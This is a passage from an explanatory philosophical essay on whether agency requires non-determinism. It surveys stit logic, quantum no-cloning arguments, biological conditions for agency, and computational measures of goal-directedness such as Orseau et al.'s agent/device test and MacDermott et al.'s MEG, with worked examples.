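Rosenblueth and colleagues excluded the clock because its movement, though orderly, does not head for any particular final condition. They excluded the roulette wheel because its makers design it to have no purpose. The bacterium belongs in the left-hand column because its runs last longer when it is moving towards food, even though its tumbles are more or less random.

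The rows classify these things at the level of signals and movements. An ideal torpedo always makes the same turn in response to the same signal, while a bacterium may either run or tumble at the same concentration of food. At a finer level, some might change rows. If deterministic laws govern the ball, the roulette wheel belongs with the clock, and if chance affects the torpedo's circuits, the torpedo belongs with the bacterium. But none would change columns.

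The 1943 essay's own wording hides this. It divided active behaviour into "purposeful" and "purposeless (or random)", so that even the ticking of a clock would count as random. But it also warned that each of its divisions picks out one interesting feature and leaves behind "an amorphous remainder: the non-class". Non-determinism is a remainder of this kind. It includes everything that isn't deterministic, and we have no reason to expect those things to have anything else in common.

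Non-determinism is therefore not sufficient for agency, and a system can be non-deterministic without being goal-directed, or goal-directed without being non-deterministic. The four examples were hand-picked, so they show that all four combinations exist but not how common each one is.

Whether agents need non-determinism is a separate question, because a necessary condition can be very broad. Ordinary fires need oxygen, for example, although most of the world's oxygen isn't near a fire. Steward could accept the whole table and reply that the torpedo pursues a goal without acting. She already accepts that an open future is not enough for agency, since an atom that decays by chance has one too.

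### Recording whose choice it is

One way to narrow non-determinism is to specify which openness belongs to which agent. Logicians do this in "stit" logic, named after the phrase "sees to it that". Nuel Belnap, Michael Perloff and Ming Xu developed it at length in *Facing the Future* (2001).

The logic pictures time as a tree. Each moment has one past but may have several possible futures, and a complete path through the tree is called a history. For each agent at each moment, the logic divides the histories that pass through that moment into groups, and each group represents one of the agent's choices. By choosing, an agent determines which group the actual history will be in, but not which history within that group will be the actual one. In the version meant for deliberation, an agent sees to it that something is the case if two conditions hold:

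1. It is the case in every history in the group the agent chooses.
2. It is not the case in at least one other history through that moment.

Suppose the woman on her way to the station can turn left or right at a corner, and that it may or may not be about to rain. Four histories pass through this moment. Her two choices group them like this:

| Her choice | Histories in the group |
|---|---|
| Left | Left and rain; left and dry |
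| Right | Right and rain; right and dry |

If she turns left, she sees to it that she goes left, because she goes left in both histories in the group. She does not see to it that it rains, because the group includes a dry history. She also does not see to it that two and two make four, because that is true in every history. Her turn and the rain are equally undetermined, but under this logic only the turn is her doing.

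In a deterministic world, only one history passes through each moment. The second condition is then never met, so nobody sees to anything. This makes the logic a clear way to state agency incompatibilism, but it is no argument for it, because the requirement of an open future is part of the definition. (A compatibilist could still use the logic by reading the histories at the agent's level, as List does.)

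Stit logic also takes as given which choices belong to which agents. Its mathematics would allow a carbon-14 atom to be listed as an agent with two choices, to decay now or not. The logic helps us work out what follows once we know whose choice something is, but it doesn't explain what makes a choice someone's own.

### Agents need to copy information

Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025) argue in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* that a purely quantum system could not be an agent, though quantum systems would seem good candidates if agency needed physical chance. They require an agent to be able to model its world, use the model to compare the results of different actions, and reliably carry out the best one.

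In their example, someone deciding whether to walk to work thinks the probability of rain is 0.8. She values the exercise at +5 and getting wet at −10, so walking is worth −5 if it rains and +5 if it doesn't. The expected value of walking is 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 5 = −3, and she should take the bus if its expected value is higher. To compare the two options, she has to use the same information in two imagined plans, which amounts to copying it.

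Quantum systems can't copy information freely. A quantum bit can be in state 0, in state 1, or in a combination of the two, α0 + β1. Suppose that a device turns 0 into 00 and 1 into 11. Quantum processes are linear, which means that they act on each part of a combination separately, so the device turns α0 + β1 into α00 + β11. But two real copies would be

(α0 + β1)(α0 + β1) = α²00 + αβ01 + βα10 + β²11,

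which is the same only if α or β is zero. It follows that no device can perfectly copy every unknown quantum state, a result known as the no-cloning theorem.

Imperfect copies are possible but not very good. Fidelity is the probability that a copy would pass a test for being the original. The best device that works equally well for every state makes two copies with a fidelity of 5/6 each, and the fidelity falls towards 2/3 as the number of copies grows. A random guess would average 1/2. Adlam and colleagues prove that even if the environment supplied a system with as many perfect copies as it needed, no linear process could always choose and carry out the better of two actions.

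The problem disappears if the system's surroundings are always in one of a known set of clearly distinct states, such as 0 or 1 but never a mixture. Large objects are effectively always in such states, because constant interaction with their surroundings singles out a set of them. Adlam and colleagues conclude that agents need these "classical" resources. They challenge proponents of quantum theories of free will to explain where the copying takes place and what the quantum part of the theory then adds.

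Adlam and colleagues use "purely quantum system" to mean one that never undergoes the sudden collapse that many physicists associate with measurement. Without collapse, the system's quantum state evolves deterministically, so their result is not evidence that chance prevents agency. The system lacks reliable copying, which an agent would need whether or not determinism is true. They say their idea of agency is compatible with both determinism and indeterminism, as long as the agent's modelling and selection are not entirely random.

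They set demanding conditions because they are interested in the kind of agency people show when they deliberate. A bacterium that only compares two concentrations would probably not meet these conditions, so the argument does not show what the simplest agents need.

### Individuality, asymmetry and normativity

The philosopher Xabier Barandiaran and his colleagues Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde proposed a definition in 2009 that is better suited to simple organisms. It does not mention determinism. An agent has to meet three conditions:

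- **Individuality.** It is distinct from its surroundings, and it maintains this distinction itself, as a cell does by renewing its membrane.
- **Asymmetry.** It is the source of its activity, rather than just being pushed around.
- **Normativity.** It regulates its dealings with its surroundings according to a norm, so that it can succeed or fail.

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) illustrates asymmetry with a wall and a bird. When a wrecking ball knocks down a wall, the energy comes from the ball and its operator, but when a bird flaps its wings, the movement comes from the bird.

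The roulette wheel meets none of these conditions, since a croupier spins it and no number counts as a failure for the wheel. Running slow makes a clock less useful to its owner but makes no difference to the clock. The torpedo is a closer case because it has its own engine and corrects its course, but its designers gave it its goal, and reaching that goal destroys it. The bacterium meets all three conditions because it renews its own membrane, drives its own flagella, and starves if it doesn't find food.

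These verdicts would be the same even if the exact state of the bacterium's molecules determined every tumble. The contrast between the wall and the bird, like Mayr's distinction between active and passive things, depends on where the movement comes from, not on whether it was inevitable.

### Agent or device?

With only a verbal definition, we still have to judge each case informally. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) propose a test that a computer can carry out. They start from Dennett's idea that we should treat something as having goals when doing so helps us predict it.

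In their experiments, a triangle moves around a grid that contains walls and four coloured balloons. The computer compares two explanations of its path. If the triangle is a device, its next move depends only on what is directly in front of it and which way it last moved, apart from some errors. If it is an agent, it takes the shortest route to one of the balloons, again apart from some errors. The computer starts by treating the two explanations as equally likely. After seeing the moves, it calculates

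P(agent, given the moves) = P(moves, if an agent) / [P(moves, if an agent) + P(moves, if a device)].

The table shows three of the results. "Surprise" is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that an explanation assigned to the whole path, so a lower number means a better prediction.

| Path | Surprise if a device | Surprise if an agent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 steps in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device, probability 1.00 |
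| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent, probability 1.00 |
| 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, probability 0.92 |

A simple deterministic program could produce either of the first two paths, but the test puts them in opposite classes. The test also classified the triangle as an agent for taking 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because the route was hard to find and reaching the balloon by accident was unlikely.

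Neither explanation fits the random path. An observer who gave each of the four directions a probability of one quarter at every step would have a surprise of 100 × ln 4, or about 138.6, which is lower than under either explanation. The test classifies the random triangle as a device only because it allows just two explanations.

A purely reactive system can still count as an agent on this test. Orseau and colleagues give the example of a network that plays the board game Go by choosing each move from the current position, without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would be an enormous list of numbers, but "it wants to win" is short and predicts its play well. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it's cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple.

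### Goal-directedness in bits

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure degrees of goal-directedness instead of sorting things into two classes. They ask how much better we can predict a system's decisions by supposing that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. They call their measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a policy π and a goal U, it is

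MEG(π, U) = max E[ Σ ( log π*(D | Pa) − log(1/n) ) ].

The sum runs over the system's decisions. D is what it does in a decision, Pa is the information it has at the time, and n is the number of options, so 1/n is the probability of each option under a random guess. E is the average over what the system actually does. U gives a value to each possible outcome.

The prediction, π*, is chosen from a set containing the most random policy for each possible level of success at U. It is the policy in that set that best predicts the system. Choosing from this set means assuming nothing about the system except how well it does at the goal.

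MacDermott and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse. A piece of cheese is equally likely to be on its left or its right. The mouse sees which, and moves towards the cheese with probability p. The allowed predictions give some probability q to its moving towards the cheese and 1 − q to its moving away. With logarithms to base 2, the score for a given q is

p log₂ q + (1 − p) log₂(1 − q) + 1,

where the 1 at the end is −log₂(1/2). This is highest when q = p. The mouse's score is therefore

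MEG = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) = 1 − H(p) bits,

where H(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. The score is 0 when p is 0.5, about 0.28 when it is 0.8, about 0.53 when it is 0.9, and 1 when it is 1. MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms and give 0.19 for a mouse with p = 0.8 and 0.69 for a perfect one, which are the same amounts in different units.

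We can compare this with how random each mouse's policy is:

| Mouse | Entropy of its move, given where the cheese is | Score for the goal of getting cheese |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes towards the cheese | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Goes towards it nine times in ten | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Tosses a fair coin | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Always goes left | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Always goes away from the cheese | 0 bits | 1 bit |

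A mouse can get the top score for a goal only by following a deterministic policy, which fits the intuition that single-minded agents look determined. But the mouse that always goes left is also deterministic, and it scores 0 because it finds the cheese only half the time. This is lower than the score of the mouse that makes random mistakes. The source of those mistakes doesn't affect the score, so physical chance and a pseudo-random number generator would give the same result.

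The last row is odd because a mouse that always avoids cheese seems to score highly for pursuing it. MacDermott and colleagues accept this result because such a consistent failure is no accident. They point out that we could make the score negative whenever a policy does worse than chance.

They also tested the measure on a small grid with a cliff along one side, where a simulated wind sometimes blew the agent an extra square towards the edge. Scores for the grid's built-in goal fell towards zero as the agent chose its moves at random more often. Agents that acted perfectly also scored lower when the researchers enlarged the target area. More ways of moving lead to a large target, so reaching it is weaker evidence that an agent was aiming for it.

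### Does the score depend on who is measuring?

The mouse that always goes left scores 0 for the goal of getting cheese, but it would score 1 bit for the goal of going left. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score for some goal defined in terms of its own actions. If we could choose any such goal, including ones that depend on where the cheese is, each mouse's score would be 1 bit minus the entropy of its move. The score would then measure only how deterministic the mouse's policy was. To measure goal-directedness, we first have to decide which outcomes could count as goals.

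Abel and colleagues argue that all judgements about agency depend on choices like this, which together make up a "reference frame". They go through conditions based on those of Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, treating adaptation as a fourth. We have to decide where an agent ends, for example whether a person's walking stick is part of them, and which variables to consider as possible causes. We also have to decide which goals are meaningful, because even a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing that. The last choice is which changes in behaviour count as adapting.

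In one run of Orseau and colleagues' experiments, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The device explanation had a surprise of 64.5, while an agent explanation that assumed a single goal had a surprise of 92.1, which would make the triangle a device. When the researchers allowed the agent to change its goal, the agent explanation's surprise fell to 30.3, which made the triangle an agent. The classification of the same path therefore depended on whether the agent explanation allowed the goal to change. Orseau and colleagues accept this kind of dependence and describe their probabilities as subjective.

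Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They imagine the mouse in a maze with no cheese. Nothing it does affects whether it gets cheese, so it scores 0 however hard it searches. Scheffler's cat at the empty mousehole raises the same problem. They also ask how we could tell whether a mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just not to be hungry. When two mice respond to each other, the calculation can quickly become unmanageable.

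Looking inside a system may not help either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained other programs to tell from a network's internal settings which task it had learned. These programs did no better than chance. The experiment shows that goals can be hard to infer from a mechanism, but other methods might have found a difference.

The maze without cheese is a weaker objection than it looks. MacDermott and colleagues treat a score as the evidence of goal-directedness that a set of variables provides, and they say that a lack of evidence does not necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness. If someone put cheese in the maze, a mouse that was searching for it would soon score higher than one that was merely wandering. It is harder to tell which cheese the mouse wants, but experiments can narrow it down, for example by feeding the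 mouse first or offering it bread.

Kagan and colleagues object to Abel and colleagues' conclusion because it would make agency a feature of an observer's perspective rather than of the system. They suggest that a system can be an agent only if its own activity changes how it processes information. A learning animal meets this condition, and they think a thermostat does not.

But their condition also depends on how we describe the system. If we count whatever changes in the animal as part of its internal state, a single unchanging rule may govern both its behaviour and its learning. In a deterministic animal, such a rule always exists. Kagan and colleagues are also not entirely consistent in their examples, since they list simple on-off thermostats both as systems without memory and as systems with it.

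A quantity can depend on a frame and still be a matter of fact. A passenger can be sitting still relative to a train while moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the ground, and both are facts. Similarly, once we choose the mouse's movements as the decisions and getting cheese as the goal, anyone who does the calculation for a mouse with p = 0.9 will get 0.53 bits. If we choose going left as the goal, we are asking a different question and will get a different number.

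The comparison with speed is limited. Physicists can convert a speed exactly from one frame to another, while Abel and colleagues say they have not yet rigorously defined their frames. We can also usually say why one frame suits a purpose better than another. For example, a biologist has good reason to ask how a mouse's movements depend on food, because the mouse will die without it.

Defining agency by non-determinism would still require us to choose where the agent ends and its surroundings begin. Abel and colleagues mention a program containing a pseudo-random number generator, which we can treat as part of the agent or its surroundings. If the generator is outside the agent, its numbers are inputs, and the agent always does the same thing when it receives the same inputs. If the generator is inside, the agent can respond differently to the same inputs. Whether the agent's policy is deterministic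 therefore depends on where we draw the boundary. Physical chance does not depend on that boundary, but it also occurs in the decay of an atom, so it does not distinguish agents from other things.
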